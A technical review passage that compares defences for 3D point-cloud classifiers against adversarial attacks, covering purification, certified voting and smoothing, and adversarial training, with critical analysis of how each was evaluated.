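IF-Defense also begins by removing outliers, as *PCLD* (2024) explains, but then uses an implicit function network to recover the surface. Such a network typically estimates whether a position is inside or outside the object, and the surface lies where the answer changes. IF-Defense then adjusts the points' coordinates to restore that surface.

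*APC* compares these methods under the same attacks. The adversarial accuracies are averages over eleven attacks on ModelNet40, and the last two accuracy columns show what each defence does to unattacked shapes:

| Defence | PointNet, attacked | DGCNN, attacked | DGCNN, clean | PointNet, clean real scans | Time per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 14.6% | 90.1% | 80.4% | none |
| Random deletion | 55.7% | 54.3% | 79.3% | 78.3% | not reported |
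| SOR | 65.8% | 69.6% | 87.5% | 79.7% | not reported |
| DUP-Net | 72.3% | 42.2% | 54.2% | 79.1% | 0.3 s |
| IF-Defense | 80.6% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 43.3% | 3.2 s |

IF-Defense gave the best protection of these four on ModelNet40, but it nearly halved PointNet's accuracy on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, probably because missing parts and clutter make the surface hard to recover. It is also far too slow for driving. Cleaning one object takes about 3.2 seconds, during which a LiDAR that scans ten times a second would complete 32 scans.

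All eleven attacks used the gradients of the classifier alone. The table therefore shows how the defences perform against an attacker who has full access to the classifier but doesn't know that the point cloud is cleaned first.

### Attacks that include the filter

Sun and colleagues tested DUP-Net against an attacker who does know. The upsampling network passes gradients like any other network, but the outlier filter doesn't, because a point is either kept or deleted. They solved this by treating the filter as a mask:

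$$M(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_i < \mu + \alpha\sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At every step, the attack runs the real filter and records which points the filter keeps. It then sends the classifier's gradient back through the upsampler to those points, treating that selection as fixed for the step, and gives the deleted points no gradient. This resembles backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a general technique that runs the true defence forwards and uses a smooth substitute to compute the gradient.

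Sun and colleagues attacked three versions of the system, each time aiming for a specific wrong label and keeping the change small without a fixed cap. The table shows adversarial accuracy:

| The attack takes into account | PointNet alone | PointNet and upsampler | Full DUP-Net | Mean $\ell_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 87.5% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0% | 23.9% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
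| PointNet and upsampler | 2.3% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| The full DUP-Net | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The original DUP-Net paper tested only the attack in the second row, where DUP-Net seems to solve the problem. In the last row, DUP-Net fails every time.

DUP-Net made the attack somewhat harder, roughly doubling the mean distance from 0.77 to 1.62. If the change were spread evenly over 1,024 points on a four-metre car, each point would move about 10 centimetres instead of about 5. An attack without a cap can keep enlarging the change until it works, so zero accuracy under such an attack doesn't by itself prove that DUP-Net is useless. The capped attacks are stronger evidence against DUP-Net, because PGD cut its accuracy to 5.4% when no coordinate could move by more than 0.01, and to 0.8% when the limit was 0.05.

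These numbers also depend heavily on the strength of the attack. In the APC tests, PointNet with DUP-Net kept 84.5% accuracy under an attack also called PGD.

### A detector that attackers can turn against the model

GvG-PointNet++, a defence from 2020, builds a detector into the classifier. For each local region of the shape, the network predicts a vector that should point to the centre of the whole object. If the predicted centre is more than 0.08 from the actual one, the network treats the region as tampered with and discards its features.

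The original tests attacked only the classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$. Sun and colleagues added the detector's own loss, $L_{\text{centre}}$, which measures how wrong the predicted centres are, and maximised

$$L_{\text{class}} - \beta \, L_{\text{centre}}$$

The minus sign steers the attack toward changes that cause a wrong label but keep the predicted centres accurate, so that the detector doesn't detect them. They also tried an attack that only pushes the predicted centres away from the real one. The network then discards so many good features that too few remain to classify the object.

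| What the attack targets | Each coordinate moves at most 0.01 | At most 0.05 | Total $\ell_2$ distance at most 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label only | 30.6% | 5.4% | 16.9% |
| The label, with accurate centres | 20.1% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| The centres only | 17.9% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Sun and colleagues say their adaptive attacks were 100% successful. For GvG-PointNet++, this is true only at the larger limits. At 0.01, the network still classified 17.9% of shapes correctly. But the defence was already weak against the plain attack in the first row.

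### Adding noise and removing it again

Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, used a diffusion model for purification. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. PointDP first adds random noise to the suspicious cloud $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\, \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and $\alpha(t)$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The defence stops adding noise at step 10 of 200, while the overall shape is still recognisable. The model then reverses the steps to remove the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. Point clouds have no texture to guide the model, so an encoder also gives it a short summary of the shape, called the latent feature. The encoder computes this summary from the attacked cloud, so the attacker can influence it.

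Across six networks, purification cost about five percentage points of accuracy on clean shapes. Sun, Nie and colleagues then tried several kinds of adaptive attack. One kind distorts the latent feature. Another computes gradients through the whole denoising process, which the paper calls BPDA. A third, known as expectation over transformation (EOT), averages gradients over many random runs, because the noise differs each time. They also used two black-box attacks, SPSA and Nattack, which estimate useful directions by trying many small changes. The table shows adversarial accuracy for three of the networks at a limit of 0.05 per coordinate:

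| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| PGD, ignoring the purification | 78.1% | 80.3% | 74.8% |
| PGD with BPDA | 77.1% | 79.2% | 73.9% |
| Stronger gradient attack with EOT | 78.0% | 79.1% | 75.9% |
| AdvPC on the latent feature | 69.9% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 76.6% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Nattack (black-box) | 75.2% | 74.4% | 76.1% |

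This is much better evidence than DUP-Net had, but these attacks may still have fallen well short of the worst case. Accounting for the purification gained PGD only about one percentage point, whereas it had been decisive against DUP-Net. Nattack, a black-box attack, did more damage than PGD with BPDA on three of the six networks, even though a good white-box attack should do at least as well. Sun, Nie and colleagues used the same comparison to argue that the gradients of other defended networks are misleading. Chance may explain part of Nattack's advantage here, because they ran the adaptive attacks on only 128 shapes, so each shape counts for 0.8 percentage points.

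The PointDP paper acknowledges that its defence relies on gradient obfuscation, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. It argues that the randomness is too complex for an attacker to account for, but says that a stronger attack could still break the defence. The repeated denoising steps also add computing time.

The same study retested IF-Defense with stronger attacks that still ignored the cleaning step. PGD with the 0.05 limit reduced accuracy to between 45.3% and 74.0%, depending on the classifier and on which of two surface networks IF-Defense used. Sun, Nie and colleagues expect an adaptive attack to reduce accuracy further, because IF-Defense starts with the same outlier filter as DUP-Net.

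Two later papers also tested diffusion purification. *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) again attacked PointDP's latent feature, using 200 steps of PGD or AdvPC, and proposed a method that further adapts the classifier at test time. *PWAVEP* tested Ada3Diff, a diffusion defence that estimates how distorted a cloud is, then chooses how much noise to add. With this defence, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 ranged from 51.1% to 82.2% across five attacks. The PWAVEP team rebuilt Ada3Diff because its official code wasn't available, and the attacks weren't adapted to the defence.

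### Filtering out the roughness

*PWAVEP* is a 2026 defence that needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, which turns the cloud into a graph, and treats the coordinates as signals on that graph. If $h_i$ is the value of one coordinate at point $i$, the roughness of the signal is

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} (h_i - h_j)^2$$

A gentle bulge adds little to this sum because neighbouring points move together. Points that jitter in different directions add a lot, and this is a high-frequency change. A simple filter that removed high frequencies everywhere would also blur real edges. PWAVEP uses graph wavelets, which measure the strength of each range of frequencies around each point, so it can treat suspicious places separately.

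It ranks the points by a score with two parts:

$$S_i = \sum_{s\ \text{high}} \|\nabla_{\psi_{s,i}} L\| + (d_i - \bar{d})^2$$

The first part measures how sensitive the classifier's loss is to the high-frequency wavelet values $\psi_{s,i}$ at point $i$. The second is large when the point's average distance to its neighbours, $d_i$, differs from the average for the cloud, $\bar{d}$. The method deletes the top 1% of points. In the next 9%, it sets the most influential high-frequency value to zero and rebuilds the coordinates. In a cloud of 1,024 points, it deletes about 10 and smooths about 92.

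Averaged over five attacks on ModelNet40, PointNet reached 76.6% accuracy with PWAVEP and 66.0% with SOR. For DGCNN, the figures were 79.1% and 65.4%. An ordinary filter that cut off all high frequencies came fairly close, at 71.9% for PointNet and 76.5% for DGCNN, so more of the benefit comes from smoothing than from choosing where to smooth. PWAVEP lowered accuracy on clean shapes by about one percentage point.

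The paper gives no running times. It says the wavelet calculation takes time nearly proportional to the size of the cloud, but the method also needs a gradient from the classifier for every input. Estimating that gradient from the classifier's outputs instead lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 19 for PointNet++.

The attackers in these tests had full access to the classifier but didn't account for PWAVEP when designing their attacks. Low-frequency attacks, which leave a smooth bulge or dent, would be an obvious way around it. The paper argues that attackers prefer high-frequency changes because they have a smaller earth mover's distance, a measure of how much movement it takes to turn one cloud into the other. That argument applies only to attackers who want to keep this distance small.

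### Learning to undo the attack

*APC*, also from 2026, trains a small network to cancel the attacker's changes. For an attacked cloud $x'$, the network outputs a correction $C$ with three numbers per point, and the classifier receives

$$\tilde{x}' = x' + C$$

The network learns from pairs of clean and attacked shapes. One part of the training loss penalises the distance between the corrected cloud and the clean one, and another penalises differences between the features the classifier computes for them. A third rewards the correct label.

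A version trained on a single type of attack reached 86.2% accuracy on that type but 74.8% on others. The final version therefore trains on three types: an attack that keeps shifted points close to their neighbours, one that hides changes in complex parts of the surface, and one that deletes points. Over the eleven ModelNet40 attacks, which include these three types, it averaged 84.7% on PointNet and 83.4% on DGCNN, more than any defence in the earlier table. Unlike IF-Defense, it also worked on real scans, with averages of 76.1% and 81.9%. A version trained to protect PointNet still gave DGCNN 81.5% accuracy on ModelNet40.

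APC lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 shapes by one percentage point and DGCNN's by 2.7 points. The correction takes 0.002 seconds, but the system runs an outlier filter first.

The attacks on APC, like those on the other defences in that comparison, targeted only the classifier. APC calls its white-box setting the hardest to defend against, but an attacker who also has access to the correction network would be harder to stop. That network is small and passes gradients, much like the upsampler in DUP-Net. When Sun and colleagues included the upsampler in their attack, accuracy with the upsampler alone fell from 23.9% to 0.0%. The mask method already gets past the outlier filter. APC may hold up better than DUP-Net did, but only an adaptive attack can show whether it does.

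### Help from images and text

*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a defence that adds prompts, which are short lists of learned numbers, to the inputs of a point-cloud model and a text model. It leaves the point cloud and both models unchanged.

Three teacher models guide the training. The first uses depth images of the object from several angles, because changes that fool a 3D network often have little effect once the shape is converted to an image. The second encodes the class names as text, and the third is a stronger point-cloud model that receives the clean shape. Training adjusts the prompts to make the protected model's features similar to those of the teachers. If the correct class isn't among a teacher's top few predictions for a shape, that teacher isn't used for that shape. The teachers aren't needed after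 training, so the defence adds no separate processing step when the model is in use.

On ModelNet40, average accuracy under eight white-box attacks was 72.6%, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training (training on attacked shapes). On ScanObjectNN, the figures were 67.4% and 64.2%. The paper also reports 59.5% for IF-Defense on ModelNet40, but that comparison is unfair because IF-Defense was applied to a model that classified 71.0% of clean shapes correctly, whereas the trained prompts raised clean accuracy to 90.5%.

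Because the prompts are part of the model, an ordinary white-box attack takes them into account. However, no attack designed specifically against this defence was tested, and the standard ones seem weak. PGD lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 63.8%, whereas other studies used PGD to bring undefended classifiers close to zero. Attacks built on a different model lowered the defended model's accuracy more than the white-box attacks did, to an average of 65.7%. Unless the two sets of attacks had different limits, the white-box attacks missed many changes that would have worked.

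### Guarantees from a vote

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, so it also holds against future attacks within that limit. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) provides this guarantee by classifying many small random subsets of the cloud and taking a vote.

Suppose an attacker alters $r$ of $n$ points. The chance that a random subset of $k$ points contains at least one of them is

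$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 10 of 1,024 points are altered and each subset has 16 points, about 85% of the subsets contain no altered points, so $q$ is about 0.15. The classifier gives those 85% the same labels as before.

In the worst case, every subset with an altered point used to vote for the correct class and now votes for the runner-up. The correct class loses a share $q$ of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share. If their original shares were $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correct class is certain to stay ahead when

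$$p_1 - p_2 > 2q$$

Ten altered points therefore require a lead of 29 percentage points. If 70% of the subsets vote for "chair" and 20% for "sofa", the lead is 50 points and the answer is safe. The required lead grows quickly with the number of altered points:

| Points altered, out of 1,024 | Subsets that avoid them all | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 29 points |
| 18 | 75% | 50 points |
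| 43 | 50% | nearly 100 points |
| 100 | 19% | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can't protect against more than 43 altered points, about 4% of the cloud. Larger subsets would be easier to classify but would include altered points more often. With subsets of 64 points, protecting against ten altered points would require a lead of 95 percentage points in the vote.

There are too many subsets to classify them all, so PointGuard classifies 10,000 random ones and calculates bounds on the true vote shares. The bounds have at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong. To allow for this uncertainty, PointGuard bases its guarantee on the lower bound for the winner's share and the upper bound for the runner-up's.

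Researchers score such defences by certified accuracy, the share of test shapes that the defence labels correctly and whose labels it can guarantee against any attack within a given limit. On ModelNet40 shapes with 2,048 points, PointGuard reached 69.7% certified accuracy when an attacker could change 30 points in any way. An ordinary PointNet had 0% accuracy under an actual attack with the same limit.

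Deleted points are easier to tolerate, because the remaining subsets contain nothing new. The runner-up can't gain votes from altered points, so a lead of $q$ is enough. The following comparison sets what PointGuard guarantees against any deletion attack beside what DUP-Net achieved against one particular attack:

| Points deleted | PointGuard, certified accuracy | DUP-Net, accuracy under one attack |
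|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73.4% | 76.1% |
| 100 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 57.7% |

PointGuard's guarantee comes within about four percentage points of DUP-Net's measured result, and a better attack could lower only the DUP-Net figures.

The method lowers accuracy on unattacked shapes because 16 points show little of an object. *EPiC* (2023) trained DGCNN for PointGuard and measured 80.5% accuracy on single subsets, while DGCNN normally classifies around 90% of complete ModelNet40 shapes correctly. Voting can recover some of the difference but takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 votes per object and ten scans a second, a car would have to run 100,000 classifications a second for every object around it.

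### A guarantee without chance

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the small probability that the guarantee is wrong. It divides the points into groups by hashing, a fixed calculation, instead of drawing random subsets. The classifier labels each group, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

If a point's coordinates alone determine its group, an added or deleted point can affect only one group. A moved point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Suppose 70 of 100 groups vote for "chair" and 20 for "sofa". Each affected group can reduce the 50-vote lead by two, so the label is safe against up to 24 added or deleted points, or 12 moved ones. The defence counts every vote, so it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities.

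Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that PointCert has much higher certified accuracy than earlier defences on ModelNet and ScanObjectNN, even though those defences give only probabilistic guarantees.

### When every point moves

Neither voting method helps against PGD, which shifts nearly every point in the cloud. If all 1,024 points have moved, even by a millimetre, every subset contains moved points and $q$ is 1. PointCert has the same problem, since every group also contains moved points.

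Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, covers this case. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote. *Position* (2025), a paper about the gap between certification and real security, gives the resulting guarantee. No change with an $\ell_2$ distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

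can alter the result, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are again the vote shares and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

$R$ is 0.73 when $\sigma = 0.5$, the value Liu, Jia and Gong used for comparison, and the vote shares are 90% and 5%. Moving all 3,072 coordinates by 0.01 gives a total distance of 0.55, so the guarantee covers the smallest PGD attack described earlier. Moving them all by 0.05 gives 2.77, which is far outside the guarantee. The noise is also severe, since 0.5 corresponds to a metre on a four-metre car. The classifier has to recognise most of these noisy shapes.

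Smoothing works poorly when an attacker can move a few points a long way. Moving a single point across the whole object can shift it by up to 3.46 on the usual scale, well beyond $R$. In the test where PointGuard certified 69.7% of shapes against 30 changed points, smoothing certified none. The two methods therefore protect against different attackers, and a certificate is useful only if its limit matches what an attacker can do.

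Rotations and deformations also move every point, but a few numbers can describe them, so a defence can add noise to those numbers instead of the coordinates. For rotations about one axis, $\sigma$ and $R$ are angles. With $\sigma = 10$ degrees and the same vote shares as before, the label is safe for any rotation of up to 14.6 degrees, however many points the object has. The same method can cover a twist described by a single angle. Lorenz and colleagues (2021) and Pérez and colleagues (2022) developed certificates for such changes. A certificate for rotations does not protect against an attacker who moves points independently.

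*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) returned to voting with FreqCert, a method meant for small shifts of every point. FreqCert builds a graph of neighbouring points, as PWAVEP does, and finds the frequency at which each point responds most strongly. It then samples overlapping subsets, each mostly of points with similar frequencies, classifies each subset and takes a vote. The reasoning is that small shifts change these frequencies gradually, so most points should stay in the same subsets.

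The proof starts from a margin that describes how close each point is to changing subsets. Even if every point stays in its subset, the points have still moved, so the guarantee also depends on the classifier giving the same answer for the moved subset. The paper also defines the margin inconsistently. The text describes the distance to the centre of any *other* frequency band, but the formula includes the point's own band, so a point exactly in the middle of its band would have a margin of zero.

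Zhou and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, and say that FreqCert is, to their knowledge, the first certification method for point clouds under continuous $\ell_2$ changes. They argue that smoothing isn't suitable because small shifts can change which points are neighbours or which ones a filter deletes. But the smoothing guarantee holds for any classifier, including one with a filter in front, as long as the number of input points stays the same. Liu, Jia and Gong had already applied smoothing to point clouds in 2021.

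## Does adversarial training work on point clouds?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, makes point-cloud networks harder to fool but still far from secure. In the most careful study of classifiers, it raised PointNet's accuracy under a strong white-box attack from about 1% to 47%. The protection often doesn't extend to other kinds of attack. Two methods from 2026 report much higher accuracy without adversarial training, but neither has been tested against an adaptive attack.

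One reason to train the model differently, instead of cleaning its input, is that an attacker can account for a fixed cleaning step when computing the attack. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, PointPillars kept 7% of its normal mAP under PGD. Rotating each scan by 22.5 degrees raised this to 60%, but it was only 8% when the attacker computed the attack on rotated scans.

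### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta, y, \theta) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a shape, $y$ its label, and $S$ the set of changes within the perturbation budget. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it:

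1. Take a batch of labelled shapes and move their points at random within the budget.
2. Run several PGD steps against the current model to raise its loss.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked shapes. Some versions add the loss on the clean shapes.
4. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the model has changed.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary update. Training with seven steps should therefore take about eight times as long as ordinary training, and 20 steps about 21 times as long. But figures from Alonso and colleagues imply that their 20-step training took only four to five times as long, perhaps because loading and preparing the data takes much of the time for such small networks.

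### Why pooling over a thousand points is a problem

Sun and colleagues, who broke DUP-Net, also ran the first detailed study of adversarial training for point clouds. They trained PointNet on ModelNet40 using seven-step PGD attacks that could change each coordinate by up to 0.05, then attacked the trained model with 200 steps under the same limit. At this limit, accuracy was 1.3% for an ordinary PointNet and 16.1% for the adversarially trained one.

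They suspected the pooling step and replaced it with several alternatives:

| Pooling in PointNet | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Maximum (the standard) | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Attention (one learned weight per point) | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool (sorting, learned weights) | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool (sorting, small convolution) | 79.8% | 30.1% |
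| DeepSym (sorting, small network) | 82.7% | 33.6% |

When a network max-pools over a cloud of 1,024 points, only the point with the largest value for a feature receives a training signal for that feature. Image networks usually pool over small windows, such as two by two pixels, so they lose much less of the signal. Sum pooling sends a signal to every point but weights them all equally, which makes it harder to tell shapes apart.

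The median has a different problem. It makes the worst case hard to find, so the seven-step attack used in training produces only weak examples, and the model learns little from them. A longer attack eventually finds stronger ones. The median version's accuracy was still falling at 1,000 steps, while the others had usually levelled off by 200.

Sorting-based pooling arranges the 1,024 values of each feature from largest to smallest and combines them with learned weights. If $\tilde F_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th largest value of feature $j$, FSPool computes

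$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{i,j} \, \tilde F_{i,j}$$

The weights (1, 0, 0, …) give the maximum, and equal weights give the sum. In the toy bottle from earlier sections, the sorted heights are 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the pooled height is 0.63, and three of the four points receive a training signal. Lowering the top point from 0.9 to 0.49 reduces the maximum by 0.41 but the weighted height by only about half as much.

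DeepSym, the team's own design, replaces the weighted sum with a small five-layer network that all features share. It adds about 600,000 parameters to PointNet's 815,000. The improvement probably comes at least partly from the sorting rather than the extra parameters, because SoftPool did nearly as well with only 355,000 parameters in total.

Training DeepSym with 20 PGD steps gave the best result, 47.0%. Under the same training, max pooling reached 18.5% and SoftPool 40.5%. The 20-step attack also allowed more total movement, since each step was a tenth of the limit and a coordinate could reverse direction several times and still cover the full distance. With seven steps of a seventh of the limit each, a coordinate can cover that distance only if every step goes in the same direction.

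These results are more trustworthy than most in the previous section, because PGD on the trained network already attacks the whole defence. Sun and colleagues also tried three black-box attacks on the 33.6% version of DeepSym, which kept 72% to 73% accuracy with 2,000 queries per shape. If the network had only hidden its gradients, the black-box attacks would probably have done better than PGD. A single-step attack would have made the max-pooling network look much more robust, since it left accuracy at 72.8%, compared with 16.1% after 200 steps.

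The study provides little evidence about newer designs because Sun and colleagues left out PointNet++ and DGCNN. They expected adversarial training to be ineffective on both models because the models' neighbour searches don't pass gradients.

### From shifting to adding and removing

Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the changes in $S$. If $S$ contains only small shifts, the model is never trained on a cloud with a distant extra point or a missing part.

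In the toy classifier, for example, if no point can move more than 0.19, the bottle's greatest height stays at 0.71 or above and its greatest distance from the axis stays at 0.69 or below, so no attack that only shifts points can succeed. But adding one distant point or deleting the highest one makes the classifier label the bottle a bowl.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *3D-ANC*, measured how well such protection carries over on ModelNet40. They fine-tuned three networks on clean shapes and on shapes altered by IFGM, an iterative gradient attack, and then tried other attacks. The table shows accuracy before and after this training:

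| Attack | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, IFGM (used in training) | 1.6% → 15.1% | 0.0% → 22.7% | 7.4% → 5.1% |
| Shifting, Xiang and colleagues | 64.4% → 48.1% | 34.6% → 28.6% | 64.7% → 59.2% |
| Shifting, AdvPC | 17.6% → 4.9% | 4.3% → 2.5% | 26.2% → 5.3% |
| Adding 256 points | 48.7% → 22.0% | 27.4% → 30.3% | 56.5% → 57.4% |
| Removing 200 points | 65.0% → 36.3% | 69.6% → 59.1% | 82.9% → 79.8% |

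The training made PointNet much more vulnerable to attacks that add or remove points, and didn't protect it against other attacks that shift points. However, it was a poor version of adversarial training, since it failed to protect PCT even against the attack used in training.

Alonso and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. They trained five networks on point clouds with shifted points, then tested them against an attack that added 100 points. On ModelNet40, the training raised all five networks' accuracy under this attack, by 2 to 20 percentage points. On the real scans of ScanObjectNN, it lowered the accuracy of three of the five. Training against one kind of edit may help against another, but the benefit can't be assumed without testing.

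### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on all three edits, with points added, removed and shifted. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) call this hybrid training in *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*. They divide the shapes of each class into equal parts, apply a different attack to each part, and add the results to the training data. Their attacks add 200 points, remove 300, or use PGD to shift points by up to 0.20 per coordinate.

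They tested eight networks against eleven attacks and report these average accuracies:

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.06% |
| Outlier removal | 75.19% |
| IF-Defense | 78.40% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| Outlier removal, hybrid training and surface reconstruction | 83.45% |

The often-quoted 83.45% therefore belongs to a combination of three defences. Hybrid training and outlier removal together did almost as well without the reconstruction.

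Training on three kinds of attack still gave uneven protection. PointNet's accuracy under PGD, which it had trained on, rose from 34.3% without a defence to 80.2%. Under L3A, a shifting attack it hadn't seen, accuracy rose only from 45.4% to 50.3%.

The 79.35% also needs checking. For four of the eight networks, the published results for hybrid training and IF-Defense are identical to two decimal places under both the KNN attack and AdvPC. On those networks, hybrid training scores only 39% to 54% under PGD, compared with 77% to 81% on the other four. Some numbers may be in the wrong row.

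It is tempting to set 83.45% beside the 47.0% of Sun and colleagues and conclude that hybrid training works better. The two tests have almost nothing in common:

| | Sun and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | PGD with 200 steps | average of eleven attacks |
| Attacker's access | full, including the defence | a separate PointNet, no knowledge of the defence |
| Limit | 0.05 per coordinate | 0.16 per coordinate, 100 points added or 200 removed |
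| Networks | PointNet with DeepSym | average of eight |
| Accuracy without a defence | about 1% | 67% |

The last row matters most. Attacks that leave undefended networks at 67% accuracy are weak, even with a larger limit, because most of them transfer poorly from one network to another. Ji and colleagues chose this setting because real attackers rarely have a model's parameters. Their result is relevant to such attackers, but it doesn't show how well the hybrid-trained network resists direct attacks.

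### Contrastive and self-supervised variants

Other researchers kept adversarial training but added a second task. PointCAT used a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of clean and altered shapes from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It also trained a separate network to generate the alterations, instead of running PGD for every batch. In 2021, several of the DeepSym researchers and others combined adversarial training with self-supervised tasks, whose answers come from the data itself, such as predicting how far a shape has been rotated.

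CAP (2023) also uses contrastive learning. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it raised PointNet's average accuracy under five attacks from 39.5% to only 43.3%.

Some "adversarial training" is meant to protect against corrupted data rather than attackers. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) removes the points a network relies on most and transforms the rest to imitate sensor damage. The network then learns from its own predictions on the clean shapes. PointNet's record shows that a network can withstand corruption and still be vulnerable to attacks.

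### Keeping the classes apart: 3D-ANC

Huang and colleagues argue that point-cloud classifiers are easy to fool because the features of different classes overlap. Their method, 3D-ANC, changes the last layer of the network and trains only on clean shapes.

The idea comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class centres spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle. For $K$ classes, the cosine of this angle is

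$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes, the angle is 120 degrees, but with the 40 classes of ModelNet40 it is only 91.5 degrees. Random directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions are almost that far apart, so any benefit probably comes more from packing each class tightly around its own direction than from the angles.

3D-ANC fixes these directions in advance and trains the rest of the network to match them. If $h$ is the feature vector of a shape and $w_k$ the direction of its class, one part of the loss has the gradient

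$$\nabla_h L = (\cos\angle(h, w_k) - 1)\, w_k$$

Training therefore pulls $h$ towards $w_k$ until the two line up. The set of directions can rotate as a whole during training, which helps because ModelNet40 has about ten times as many chairs as bowls. A second loss pulls each shape towards the average of its class and pushes it away from the nearest other class. For example, it pushes a desk away from the tables.

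The average accuracies under five attacks on ModelNet40 are high, and clean accuracy rises slightly too:

| Network | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, 3D-ANC | Clean, ordinary | Clean, 3D-ANC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5% | 78.8% | 86.2% | 87.1% |
| DGCNN | 27.2% | 80.9% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| PCT | 47.5% | 77.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% |

The fixed directions alone raised PointNet's average by 38.1 percentage points, out of a total gain of 39.3. The other parts mainly restored accuracy on clean shapes. On ShapeNet, a larger collection of 3D models, 3D-ANC lowered PointNet's clean accuracy from 78.6% to 74.1%.

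The protection may be weaker than it looks, partly because some of the attacks were mild. The shifting attack by Xiang and colleagues left the ordinary PointNet at 64.4% accuracy, although in its original test it had succeeded every time, even at the harder task of producing a chosen label. Four attacks designed to preserve the shape did more damage, lowering the accuracy of DGCNN with 3D-ANC to 54.8% on average and to 28.4% for one of them, SI.

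The extended version of *3D-ANC* (2025) also describes an outlier filter that runs before the classifier. The filter alone raised DGCNN's average only to 31.4%, so it can't account for the whole gain, but a white-box attacker would include it in the attack. A second concern is that the gradient above vanishes when $h$ lines up with $w_k$, so an attack that follows the training loss starts with almost no gradient to follow. An attack on the gap between class scores might avoid this.

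Huang and colleagues report no adaptive attack. They report a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy under attack and how well the classes separate, but it is calculated from only nine versions of PointNet, four of which use their own method.

### Ignoring harmless changes: MAPR

Alonso and colleagues suspect that networks are too sensitive to harmless changes along the surface. Their method, MAPR, penalises this sensitivity and uses no adversarial examples.

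MAPR first adds 17 numbers to the three coordinates of each point. One estimates how sharply the surface bends there. The others are averages of the coordinates and of a density signal over neighbourhoods of four sizes. Training then compares each shape $X$ with a copy $X'$ that has been slightly rotated and jittered. If $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities that the network gives the two versions, and $\Phi$ stands for the 17 added numbers at all points, the extra loss is

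$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{D(p, q)}{\|\Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $D$ measures how different the probabilities are and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the answer changes a lot although the geometry has changed little.

The details don't fully match this aim. The density signal starts at 1 for every point, and the averaging weights add up to 1, so its average is always 1. Four of the 17 numbers therefore carry no information. The averaged coordinates also rotate with the object, so the formula treats a rotation as a change in geometry and penalises the network less for reacting to it.

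Even so, MAPR improved the average accuracy under eight attacks for all five networks on both data sets. The mean gain was 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.83 on ScanObjectNN. The ModelNet40 averages are:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 44.2% | 53.1% |
| PointNet++ | 42.6% | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| DGCNN | 45.6% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
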